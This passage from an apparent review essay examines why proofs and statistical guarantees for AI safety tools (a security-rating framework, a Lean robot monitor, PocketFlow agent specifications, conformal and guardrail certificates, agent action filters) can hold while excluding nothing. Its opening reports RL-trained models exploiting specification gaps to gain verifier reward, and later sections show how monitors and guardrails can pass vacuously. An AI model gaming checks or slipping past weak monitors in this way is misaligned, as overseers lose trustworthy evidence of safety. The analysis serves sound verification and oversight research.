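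Supplying a model with specifications doesn't solve the problem if they are weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan trained models to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications, for example by returning a constant when the only requirement was that the result be at least 0. Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its programs after seeing the verifier's errors. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the smaller improvement is better evidence that the model learned to write correct programs.

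*SpecRL* describes a reward for contracts that pass the verifier, which depends on how many wrong outputs the contract rejects. One example is a method that finds the largest number in an array, or returns −1 if the array is empty. Its test set includes the wrong outputs 3, 14 and 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array.

| Contract | Wrong outputs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
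| No requirement on the result | none | 0 |
| For non-empty arrays only, the result is at least as large as every element | 3 | 0.25 |
| The result is at least as large as every element and, if the array isn't empty, is one of them | 3, 14, 100 | 0.75 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a verification success rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than one trained only to imitate examples, and its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher. But *SpecRL* gets the right outputs by running the program, so the reward measures how closely a contract describes the code. If the program were faulty, the reward would favour a contract that describes the faulty behaviour over one that describes the intended behaviour, which couldn't pass the verifier. This kind of training therefore suits code that people already trust.

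Better feedback can improve specifications without any training. Misu and colleagues first used an optimiser to rewrite prompts to increase verifier acceptance, but none of its prompts beat the best handwritten one. They then gave coding agents the scores for right and wrong outputs and evaluated the final contracts on separate test cases. On one benchmark, the share of methods for which Codex wrote an adequate contract rose from 60% to 75%, while its verification rate stayed at 88%. For Claude Code, the share of adequate contracts rose from 52% to 62%, but its verification rate fell from 86% to 74%, so the feedback would have appeared to make it worse if only verification rates were compared.

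## Three published AI safety verifications, examined

A weak contract for finding the largest number in a list is easy to spot, because everyone agrees which outputs are wrong. There is rarely such agreement for AI safety tools, but a reader can put a bad component into the tool and work out which of its theorems still hold. Three verifications from 2026 describe their rules in enough detail for this test. They cover a system that rates the security of AI projects, a monitor that decides when a robot should stop, and a program that limits what an AI agent can do.

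### Security ratings that passed 302 checks

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) set out to make security assessments of AI systems repeatable. They object that the outcome of many existing methods depends on who does the assessment. In their framework, an assessor inspects a project's files and scores its controls, such as access limits and vulnerability scanning, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). Fixed rules then turn these scores into a "feasibility" rating, from 0 to 3 (easiest to carry out), for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations.

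The rules have two stages. A human-written mapping first assigns each mitigation a list of mandatory controls and a list of interchangeable ones. The mitigation's strength is then that of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest interchangeable control, whichever is lower. An empty list counts as 3.

For each attack, people also divide the mitigations into core and optional ones. The attack's rating is the highest number whose rule applies:

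- 3: some core mitigation has strength 0.
- 2: every core mitigation has at least strength 1, and either some core mitigation has exactly 1 or some optional one has 0.
- 1: every core mitigation has at least strength 2, and either some core mitigation has exactly 2 or some optional one has 1.
- 0: every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one has at least 2.

Huang and colleagues used an automatic solver to search for violations of four properties. They ran 302 checks covering 32 mitigations and 54 attacks.

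| Property | What would violate it | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | A strength or rating outside the scale from 0 to 3 | 86 |
| Totality | A set of scores to which no rule applies | 54 |
| Ordered consistency | A rating whose own rule doesn't apply, or a higher rule that does | 108 |
| Monotonicity | A rating that rises when controls get stronger | 54 |

The solver found no violations. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is "a well defined and governance ready decision function".

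The paper doesn't mention it, but the rules reduce to one formula. Let a be the strength of the weakest core mitigation and b the strength of the weakest optional one, with 3 in place of either if there are none. Then

feasibility = max(3 − a, g(b)), where g(0) = 2, g(1) = 1 and g(2) = g(3) = 0.

There are only 16 combinations of a and b, so it is easy to confirm that the formula and the published rules agree on all of them:

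| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four properties hold no matter which controls the mapping assigns to each mitigation or which mitigations are core. Every strength is either 3 or one of the control scores, so every strength stays on the scale. Totality holds because the table has no gaps. Ordered consistency restates the definition of the rating as the highest number whose rule applies. Monotonicity holds because raising a control's score can't lower any minimum or maximum, so a and b can't fall. The ratings in the table never rise from top to bottom or from left to right.

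The four properties would still hold for a mapping that assigned no controls to any mitigation. Every mitigation would then get strength 3 by default, and every attack would get a rating of 0, even for a project with no security at all.

The published experiment would not produce these ratings, because it leaves out any attack whose mitigations have no controls that an assessor can check in the project's files. Under the empty mapping, it would leave out every attack. A mapping in which every mitigation depends only on version pinning, which means fixing the exact versions of the software a project uses, would avoid this exclusion. KServe, a system for running AI models, scored 3 for version pinning and 0 for vulnerability scanning, abuse detection and threat modelling. This mapping would rate every attack on KServe as 0, and the four properties would still hold.

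Huang and colleagues don't use a mapping like this. They call their own a governance policy rather than an objective fact, keep it under version control with a logged reason for each change, and test how much the results depend on it. One variant, which makes every control mandatory, gave a rating of 3 to every attack on all five projects, and strengthening eight controls to the maximum didn't change any of these ratings. By the formula, this variant also has all four properties, though its ratings can't be used to distinguish one project from another.

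To detect such mappings, they recommend checking a few representative projects. A policy is too strict if more than about 90% of attacks get a 3 in most of those projects. A similar check for ratings of 0 finds policies that are too lenient. These checks would flag the empty mapping if it were applied to all the attacks, but they would not flag the version-pinning mapping. Based on the published scores, the version-pinning mapping would give all 54 attacks a 0 for KServe, a 2 for two other projects and a 3 for the remaining two. No rating dominates in more than two of the five projects, so the policy would appear to discriminate well.

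### What the 302 checks do exclude

Whether the 302 results are empty depends on the comparison class. If it contains every possible mapping, with the rules fixed, the results exclude nothing, though the check could still catch compiler mistakes because the solver examined the compiled rules. If the class instead contains every way of filling in the 16 entries of the table above with numbers from 0 to 3, it has 4¹⁶ members, or about 4.3 billion. Only 24,696 of these tables have entries that never rise as mitigations get stronger, so monotonicity alone excludes almost the whole class.

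Suppose, for example, that the compiler dropped the part about optional mitigations from the rule for a rating of 1. A project with a = 3 and b = 1 would match no rule, because the rule for 0 requires b to be at least 2. The totality check would find this case. It is sensible to check for such gaps automatically in a system with dozens of attacks and frequent updates from an outside catalogue.

Monotonicity can also help when assessors disagree about the scores. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls for each of two projects. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and differed by more than one level only once, when one gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2.

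The published data show that this disagreement hardly matters. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues copied KServe and added automatic code scanning and a generated inventory of its software components. This raised the scanning score from 0 to 3 and the inventory score from 0 to 2, but only one of the 54 ratings changed, from 1 to 0. Because the ratings are monotonic in the scores, raising the scanning score alone to 2 can't lower any rating further than both changes together did. So the assessors' disagreement could have affected at most one rating, by one level.

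The theorem can't show which assessor was right, however, and other disagreements may matter more. A rating depends on the weakest core mitigation, so one low score can determine it. For the same reason, strengthening eight of KServe's controls raised the number of attacks rated 0 from two to nine but left 19 attacks at 3. Each of those 19 still had a core mitigation with strength 0, which improvements elsewhere couldn't offset.

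A property that names a specific control and attack would constrain the mapping. One candidate is "if a project has no access control, an attack that copies its model through the public interface gets a 3", which the version-pinning mapping would violate. Huang and colleagues suggest access control as a natural core mitigation for such attacks. Someone who has seen the mapping might copy its mistakes, so ideally someone who hasn't would write these properties.

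### A robot monitor and its risk classifier

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor, written in Lean, for workspaces shared by people and robots. Such a monitor may have to slow or stop the robot when someone comes too close. The monitor runs the same definitions that appear in the theorems, so no separate program could differ from the verified one.

At each check, the monitor receives the distance between human and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. A classifier uses these readings, along with thresholds for distance, speed and force, to assign one of four risk levels. A policy lists the actions allowed at each level, and the monitor takes the mildest of them.

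| Assessed risk | Allowed actions | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0: safe | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0: continue |
| 1: warning | 1, 2, 3 | 1: reduce speed |
| 2: danger | 2, 3 | 2: protective stop |
| 3: emergency | 3 | 3: emergency stop |

Rashid claims "rigorous correctness guarantees" for the monitor and gives three main theorems. Each holds for all thresholds and all readings:

- Policy soundness: the policy allows the action that the monitor takes.
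- Safe continuation: if the monitor lets the robot continue, the assessed risk is "safe".
- Minimal intervention: no allowed action is milder than the one the monitor takes.

All three properties concern what happens after the classifier has given its answer. The paper doesn't prove them this way, but they can be restated using the numbers for risks and actions in the table. At risk n, the policy allows every action m with m ≥ n, and the monitor takes action n. Policy soundness then becomes "n ≥ n", safe continuation becomes "if n = 0, then n = 0", and minimal intervention becomes "if m ≥ n, then n ≤ m". These statements are true for every n, so they hold however the classifier arrived at n.

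Now replace the classifier with one that always answers "safe". The robot keeps moving at full speed with its arm pressed against someone's chest, and the monitor ignores the emergency signal. All three theorems still hold:

- The policy allows the robot to continue when the assessed risk is "safe".
- The monitor lets the robot continue only when the assessed risk is "safe", because the assessed risk is never anything else.
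- No action is milder than continuing.

The paper also describes the second theorem as preventing unsafe continuation. In the theorem, "safe" refers only to the classifier's output, but a reader could easily take the description to mean that the robot never continues when a person is in danger.

Some of the supporting results have the same limitation. Rashid proves that warnings lead to reduced speed, dangers to a protective stop and emergencies to an emergency stop. With the replacement classifier, these results hold vacuously because none of the three levels ever occurs. Another result is that the monitor is deterministic. If that means the monitor takes the same action whenever it has the same readings and thresholds, every function in Lean is deterministic in that sense. Rashid also proves that additional hazards, such as excessive speed, never lower the risk level the classifier first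 assigned from the distance. A classifier that starts at "safe" and never raises the level also satisfies this.

The main theorems do determine the table from risk to action. If every risk level can occur, the counts match those for the 256 gates in the earlier example. Policy soundness leaves 24 tables, and adding minimal intervention leaves only the published one. Safe continuation then adds nothing, because the policy already forbids continuing at any level above "safe". If a programmer accidentally swapped "reduce speed" and "protective stop", the proofs would fail, which makes them a useful check on a small but very important piece of code.

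### Seven scenarios and a missing theorem

The paper also has theorems that depend on the classifier. Rashid defines seven situations on an assembly line and proves which risk level and action the monitor produces in each. The robot may continue in two of them, when nobody is present and when the person is at a safe distance. The other five involve a person who is somewhat close, a person who is very close, excessive speed, excessive force and an emergency signal. The classifier that always outputs "safe" gets these five wrong, so the theorem about the whole sequence fails for that classifier.

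The scenarios also serve as non-vacuity witnesses. They show that all four risk levels can occur, so the main theorems constrain every row of the table.

But seven scenarios are only seven test cases, even when Lean checks the results. A classifier could give the expected answers for those exact readings and "safe" for everything else, and it would pass the scenario theorems as well as the three main ones. With that classifier, the robot would not stop for a person standing one centimetre closer than in the protective stop scenario.

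What would exclude this classifier is a theorem that connects readings directly to actions, for example:

*If a person is present and closer than the stop distance, the monitor orders at least a protective stop.*

The three main theorems don't include this, but it should be easy to prove for the classifier the paper describes. According to Rashid, the classifier starts from the distance and thresholds, and further hazards never lower the result. Similar theorems could cover excessive force and the emergency signal. Together, these theorems would rule out both bad classifiers for all readings, which testing can't do.

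Rashid's main theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, including a stop distance of zero and a force limit that no robot could reach. With those thresholds, neither distance nor force would ever cause even the correct classifier to order a protective stop. The paper says that the stop distance is meant to be smaller than the warning distance, but the printed definition of the thresholds doesn't require it.

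A suitable stop distance depends on the equipment. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) gives the formula from a technical specification for robots that work near people. The minimum distance is a sum that includes how far the person and the robot can move while the system reacts, how far the robot travels while stopping, and possible errors in both measured positions. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second. If the sensors take that long to report and the stop distance is 0.5 metres, a person can reach the robot before the monitor receives a reading that should stop it, even if the monitor responds correctly to every reading it receives.

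Rashid acknowledges that collecting sensor data is outside the paper's scope, that whoever installs the system must validate the thresholds, and that the monitor hasn't yet run on a physical robot.

### Checking the specifications for PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a small framework for building AI agents. Its central loop takes each action a language model proposes and passes it to the code that carries it out. In 2026, researchers published a Dafny proof that this loop permits file reads only inside a chosen folder, tool calls only from an approved list, and no more than a set number of steps. The proof assumes nothing about the language model except that it proposes one of four types of action, so it holds even if the model is hostile.

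Language models also wrote the specification, the formal description of the loop, and the proof, so the researchers had to guard against a specification that merely described whatever the code did. Their main safeguard was to withhold the code from the step that writes the property. That step receives a template for the property and a description of the interface, which lists the kinds of action and data involved. Later steps have access to the code but can't change the property.

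The researchers express this in terms of information theory. Once the interface description, the template and the language model are fixed, the property has zero mutual information with the code, so the code can't influence it any further. They conclude that the barrier rules out tautological specifications by construction.

That is true of specifications that copy the code, but not of empty specifications in general. A language model that always wrote the property "true" would also produce specifications with zero mutual information with the code. The interface description could also cause problems, because it is written in an earlier step with the help of a model that explores the code. If the description leaves out a kind of action, the property writer cannot detect the omission.

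The researchers added three automatic gates that every specification must pass before the final attempt at verification:

1. The specification must be valid Dafny, and the check must finish within 30 seconds.
2. In a copy of the proof, the pipeline removes almost everything from the main invariant and empties the lemmas. Verification of this copy must fail.
3. A language model introduces a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification of this copy must fail too.

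The second gate tests for vacuity. If the proof still works with its contents removed, the specification can't require much. The third, which the researchers call discrimination, adapts the mutation method of Goldweber and colleagues. Both gates change only the proof file, not the property or the main theorem.

An altered copy's failure at these gates is weaker evidence than it may seem. Dafny often needs lemmas as hints, so an emptied proof can fail because the solver gets stuck, even if the property is true of every system. A specification can also have several parts, and one part that constrains the system is enough to make both altered copies fail, so the gates can pass a specification in which another part constrains nothing.

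### A predicate about an empty list

The researchers found an example of this in their own experiments. They ran the pipeline on two agents, each with and without the barrier. For the agent that reads files, the template fitted well and the barrier made little difference. The version without the barrier contained some extra details from the code but wasn't tautological.

The other agent looks up documents to answer questions, and it should read only documents on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. It did have one for tool calls, with this requirement:

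```
forall call :: call in tool_calls ==> call in allowed_tools
```

With the barrier, the language model had to fit the agent into the template, so it treated each document as a tool call and the approved documents as the allowed tools. The names were misleading, but the requirement meant the agent could read only approved documents.

Without the barrier, the language model could distinguish documents from tools. It left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step, so the list stayed empty and the requirement was true because there were no calls to check. The verified property did not restrict which documents the agent read.

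| | Code hidden from the property writer | Code visible |
|---|---|---|
| What a document read does to `tool_calls` | Adds an entry | Nothing |
| What the requirement means for this agent | It reads only approved documents. | Nothing, since the list is always empty. |
| Three gates | Passed | Passed |
| Final verification | Passed | Passed |

The gates missed the problem because they tested the part of the proof that describes how the loop moves from one state to the next. That part was strict enough to make both altered copies fail. The gates didn't separately test whether each safety requirement ever applied to anything.

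It is a little surprising that the model with more information wrote the specification that constrained less. Its decision not to call documents tools was reasonable, but it mistakenly kept a requirement that no longer protected anything. The barrier helped here, but two agents are too few to show how often it would help.

To fix this, the researchers propose a template-fitness check before the final verification. For each safety requirement, the pipeline would have to confirm that the agent can reach a state in which the relevant list isn't empty, which is the same idea as a cover statement. They also suggest generating a new template for each agent from its interface description, so that an agent that reads documents gets a field for documents.

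The check would catch this case, but it has the usual limitation of cover statements, because one entry in the list would satisfy it. If a specification recorded only the first document that the agent read, the check would pass regardless of what the agent read afterwards. Comparing the recorded list with the documents that the agent opened in a test run would reveal the missing entries.

### What the three proofs take as given

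In all three cases, the proof covers a decision rule and takes the rule's inputs as given. The security framework turns scores into ratings consistently, but people choose the scores and the mapping. The robot monitor takes the right action for the risk level it receives, but that level depends on the classifier, the sensors and the thresholds. PocketFlow's loop enforces its policy, but the policy can't restrict kinds of events that the specification leaves out.

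Kang and Kim describe more generally what a safety proof depends on but does not establish: the verifier is sound, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. Mathematicians face the first three as well, but they usually treat them as shared background instead of re-examining them for each theorem. Kang and Kim argue that nobody can take the match with the deployed system for granted, because an attacker will test it.

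Older evidence also suggests that this is where many failures occur. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the thin layer of code connecting the verified parts to the network and the disk. One server, for example, crashed because its developers had assumed that a single read from the network would always return a whole request. The proofs evidently helped, since none of the bugs was in the verified protocols, while mature systems without proofs had many bugs in theirs.

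These connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines of code, so testing them thoroughly was practical. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that focused on them and skipped the verified code, and the tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The equivalent for the robot monitor would be to test the sensors, thresholds and classifier with people moving at realistic speeds. The security framework could be tested in a similar way by having several experts write the mapping independently and comparing the resulting ratings.

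## Bounded probabilities, statistical guarantees and runtime checks

Testing a classifier or sensor gives error rates instead of proofs, so many claims about AI systems are statistical. A statistical guarantee can be just as empty as a logical one. The simplest case is a guarantee that a number will stay within a range it can't leave.

Most classifiers end with the softmax function. The network computes a raw number zᵢ for each of K classes, and softmax turns these into

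pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Every term is positive and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1. This is true whether the network is trained or has random weights. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the outputs look like probabilities, but nothing guarantees that they are any good.

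Calibration, by contrast, is a property a network can lack. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their average loss ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another.

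Calibration doesn't exclude every useless system either. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a monitor that gives every answer a risk score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated. Measuring how often a bad output gets a worse score than a good one can catch this. Random scores would get 0.5. In Kotte's experiments, a confidence score based on token probabilities got between 0.49 and 0.62 on seven of the eight datasets. A score based on whether repeated answers agree did better, getting between 0.60 and 0.82 on all eight.

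### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as making no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Suppose there are ten classes, 99 labelled calibration examples and a target of 90%. The steps are:

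1. Take any classifier that learned from other data.
2. Choose a score for each pair of an input and a label, where a high score means a poor fit. One option is 1 minus the softmax output for that label.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the 99 examples, and let q be the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With n examples and an allowed error rate α, q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score.

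The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that the 99 examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from a single population meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The returned set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100 without ties and at least 90/100 with them.

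The argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Suppose the scorer gives every label a random number between 0 and 1. Then q will be about 0.9, each of the ten labels gets into the set about 90% of the time, and the average set has nine labels. The coverage is still 90%. An accurate classifier has the same guarantee but would usually return one or two labels, so the size of the sets indicates how good the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates make this point and call the sets from a random scorer useless.

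The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If 80% of the inputs are in English and 20% are in Welsh, the sets could contain the right label for every English input but only half the Welsh ones. Developers with enough examples can calibrate each language separately.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Attackers, for example, don't draw their prompts at random from the calibration data. Kotte tested a version of the method that limits the average loss of a model's answers instead of the coverage of sets. When it was calibrated on one dataset and applied to another, it exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) discuss a further difficulty in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Each step an AI agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the steps in a log aren't independent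 draws. Replacing the underlying model also means collecting new logs and estimating the probabilities again.

### Certificates for language models

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses related methods to certify a language model's answers. A second model, called a guardrail, checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the guardrail rates a claim as too risky, the system rewrites it. A theorem gives an upper bound on the average risk of the finished answers, at a chosen confidence level. In experiments with prompts designed to make the model misbehave, the measured risk stayed below the bound.

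But the paper defines the risk of an answer y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y),

where G is the probability that the guardrail gives to "safe". The certificate therefore limits the guardrail's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the guardrail rated every answer as perfectly safe. With 100 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the paper's formula would give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, for any language model, including one that explained how to make nerve gas.

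If the guardrail is good, the bound is useful because it rules out models whose answers the guardrail often rates as unsafe. To turn the bound into a claim about harm, we also need to measure how often the guardrail misses harmful answers. We should sample the system's finished answers for this, because the system rewrites whatever the guardrail flags, and the harmful answers that remain are mostly ones the guardrail can't detect.

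Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many times a model can respond to a prompt before it produces something unsafe. For example, a model asked for a joke might tell several harmless ones before an offensive one. For each prompt, the method returns a number L, and for roughly 90% of prompts the first unsafe response should come at attempt L or later. This guarantee holds however bad the underlying predictor is. Responses to the same prompt may depend on one another, but the prompts must be drawn independently from one population.

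No unsafe response can come before the first attempt, so a method that always returned the lower bound L = 1 would always be right. A larger L is more informative. The guarantee also depends on the classifier that decides which responses count as unsafe, which the method doesn't test.

### Meeting a target by declining to answer

A system that may decline to answer can meet an accuracy target by declining often. Suppose the underlying model is wrong 24% of the time, and at most 10% of the answers the system gives may be wrong. Even if the system declines only when the model is wrong, the fraction of questions it declines, d, must satisfy (0.24 − d)/(1 − d) ≤ 0.10, so d must be at least 15.6%. Kotte gives the general minimum as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the model's average loss and α is the target. On a set of questions that models got wrong 80% of the time, the minimum is 78%.

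These figures are for a confidence score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, the system can meet the target only by never answering.

Kotte also tested a monitor that declined whenever it couldn't certify the target. It had no violations in the 16 cases where the datasets differed, but a monitor that always declined would have had the same record. Kotte's monitor didn't always decline. On data where the target was achievable, it let through between 65% and 97% of the outputs.

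Another method in the same study adjusts its confidence threshold after each question. It moves the threshold by a constant c times the difference between the target α and the loss it has just observed, and it counts a declined question as no loss. Adding up T of these steps gives

average loss = α − (final threshold − initial threshold) / (cT).

If the threshold never hits the ends of its range, the last term shrinks towards 0 as T grows, so the average approaches the target on any data. Kotte calls this "an algebraic property of the update" and distinguishes it from a limit on errors among the answers given. A system that answered one question in eight, and got 80% of those wrong, would have an average loss of 10%.

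### Bounds that are true but empty

No probability exceeds 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more excludes nothing. Suppose a developer proves that each action an agent takes has at most a 0.001 chance of a harmful failure, and the agent takes 2,000 actions. The usual way to combine these figures without further assumptions is the union bound, which adds them up:

P(at least one failure) ≤ 2,000 × 0.001 = 2.

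This would be true of any agent. If each action has exactly a 0.001 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If one hidden cause makes either all the actions fail or none of them, the probability is 0.1%. To get a union bound of 1% over 2,000 actions, the developer would have to prove that each action has at most a 0.000005 chance of failing.

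Lower bounds become empty when they reach 0. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of protection for agents, which work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the probability that all three work is at least

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2).

With 99% for each layer, the bound is 97%. With 66% for each layer, it is 0.

Assuming that detectors fail independently can affect a bound more than their measured miss rates do. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) considers several detectors for catastrophic requests, where harm occurs only if all of them miss the same request. If three detectors each miss 5%, the chance that all three miss is at most 5% in general and at most 0.0125% if they fail independently. But detectors that share training data tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that makes every detector useless, and they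 fail independently otherwise. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³, or about 1.01%, and adding detectors cannot bring it below 1%.

A correction term can also use up a guarantee. The theorem of Davidov and colleagues subtracts

√((2w² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n)

from the target coverage, where n is the number of calibration prompts, 1 − δ is the confidence level and w is the largest statistical weight that any prompt receives. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and w = 20, the correction is about 1.55, and a target of 90% becomes a guarantee of at least −65%. With n = 10,000 and w = 2, the guarantee is about 84%. Their method puts a cap on the weights, which keeps the correction under control.

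### Vacuous generalization bounds

Machine learning researchers have long called such results vacuous. A generalization bound limits how badly a model can do on new data, given how well it did on its training data. Classical bounds depend on the number of parameters, and for neural networks they often allow error rates above 100%, according to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds in 2017 for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Zhou and colleagues did so in 2019 at the scale of ImageNet, a large image collection, and Lotfi and colleagues did so in 2024 for large language models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites all three results.

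Researchers have since looked for non-vacuous bounds in newer settings. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies choosing the best prompt for a task, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training on answers that a program can check. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) aims for tighter bounds based on the quality of a model's internal representations.

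A bound can be non-vacuous and still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* bounds a model's loss when predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2 Small's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The model's measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens. With 200,000 calibration samples, the upper bound on its loss was 14.84 bits, or about 29,000 tokens, which is only slightly better than guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. The bounds for Gemma-2B, a larger model, were non-vacuous with either sample size. These figures measure only how well a model predicts text, so they don't limit how often it gives harmful answers.

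### Runtime checks that never fire

A runtime check tests a condition on the real system as it runs, rather than on a model of it. But if a check has never fired, it is hard to tell whether nothing has gone wrong or the check can't fire.

Some assertions can't fail because the variable's type already guarantees them, like a test that an unsigned number is at least 0. Others may not run at all; for example, Python skips every `assert` statement when a program is run with `-O`. But an assertion that looks pointless may be useful, as when a range check on a risk score catches NaN.

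A monitor can also wait for an event that never comes. One that looks for calls to a tool named `delete_file` will stay silent if the agent deletes files from the command line. An alarm threshold may be out of reach too. Eslamimehr describes a running total of evidence about a session,

Eₜ = ρEₜ₋₁ + wₜrₜ,

where rₜ is the risk of the latest event, wₜ is the reliability of the evidence and ρ, which is less than 1, makes old evidence fade. A short proof shows that if the total starts at 0 and each wₜrₜ is between 0 and 1, it never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ). That holds whatever the events are, so it gives no information about them, but it does help with setting the alarm. If ρ is 0.9, the total always stays below 10, and an alarm set at 12 would never go off. An alarm set at 9 would need at least 22 events, even if each had the highest possible risk.

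Eslamimehr also uses monitors with three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. This suggests a quick test. If the verdict is already "true" before the system has done anything, the property is a tautology.

By contrast, a runtime monitor always returns "unknown" for the rule that every flagged answer eventually gets a review, because no finite log can prove or refute that rule. The monitor can report a violation only if the rule sets a deadline for the review.

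### Vacuity in testing

Ball and Kupferman distinguish two ways for a set of tests to pass vacuously. Strong vacuity is the kind model checkers look for. Weak vacuity means that part of the specification made no difference in the tests people ran, so either there is also strong vacuity or they need more tests.

One approach treats a runtime monitor as a small state machine that follows each run and gets stuck when it meets a violation. The tests pass vacuously if they would still pass with one of the monitor's transitions removed. If the monitor never has a choice of next state, detecting this takes almost no extra work. The monitor marks each transition it takes, and any transition still unmarked when the tests end indicates a vacuous pass.

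In one example, a circuit should acknowledge every request immediately or within two more steps. Three test sequences passed, and together they used every transition of the circuit. But they never used the monitor's transition for an acknowledgement that arrives late and without a new request. The circuit can send an acknowledgement only at the same moment as a request, so if it doesn't acknowledge the first request immediately, it can't do so until another one arrives. A test with a single request would have exposed the bug.

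The same approach works for ordinary programs if the specification is a program that checks outputs. In another of Ball and Kupferman's examples, a program should replace every 01 in a string with 21. When it finds two zeros in a row, it copies both and moves on, so it overlooks a 1 that comes next. The input 0110100 uses every branch of this program and produces the right output, but it never reaches the checking program's separate case for 001. Trying 001 reveals the bug, because the output is 001 instead of 021.

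### A layer that never blocks harmless actions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a layer that inspects each action an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command or a database query. It then allows the action, allows it with a warning, sends it to a human for review, or blocks it. Fixed rules decide some cases and a language model judges others. The layer's "safety invariant" is that it never blocks a harmless action outright, and it made no such blocks in a simulation of 45,000 actions.

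A layer that never blocked anything would match this record, as would one that sent every action to a human. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem in their own architecture, where a layer that blocked every action could receive a safety certificate.

Yang states that the invariant holds by construction, but the layer only estimates which actions are harmless. It blocks actions that it classifies as dangerous with high confidence, so it would break the invariant if it classified even one harmless action that way. The reported zero is therefore better understood as a measurement than as a guarantee.

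The figure of 45,000 also overstates the evidence, because it includes dangerous actions as well as harmless ones and because the simulation replayed stored verdicts instead of running the language model again each time. Yang's percentages for the held-out test set imply that it had 58 harmless actions and 87 dangerous ones. If the harmless actions were a random sample, zero blocks among 58 would be compatible with a true block rate of up to 5% for such actions, at 95% confidence. Zero blocks among 45,000 independent harmless actions would put that rate below 0.01%.

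Yang also published results for dangerous actions, and they are much more informative. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless action that gets any verdict other than "allow", and a miss is a dangerous action that the layer allows, with or without a warning. The first two rows are stand-ins, and the rest are results on the held-out set.

| Layer | False alarms on harmless actions | Missed dangerous actions |
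|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 0% | 100% |
| Sends everything to a human | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Fixed rules with additions for cloud systems | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 1.7% | 4.6% |

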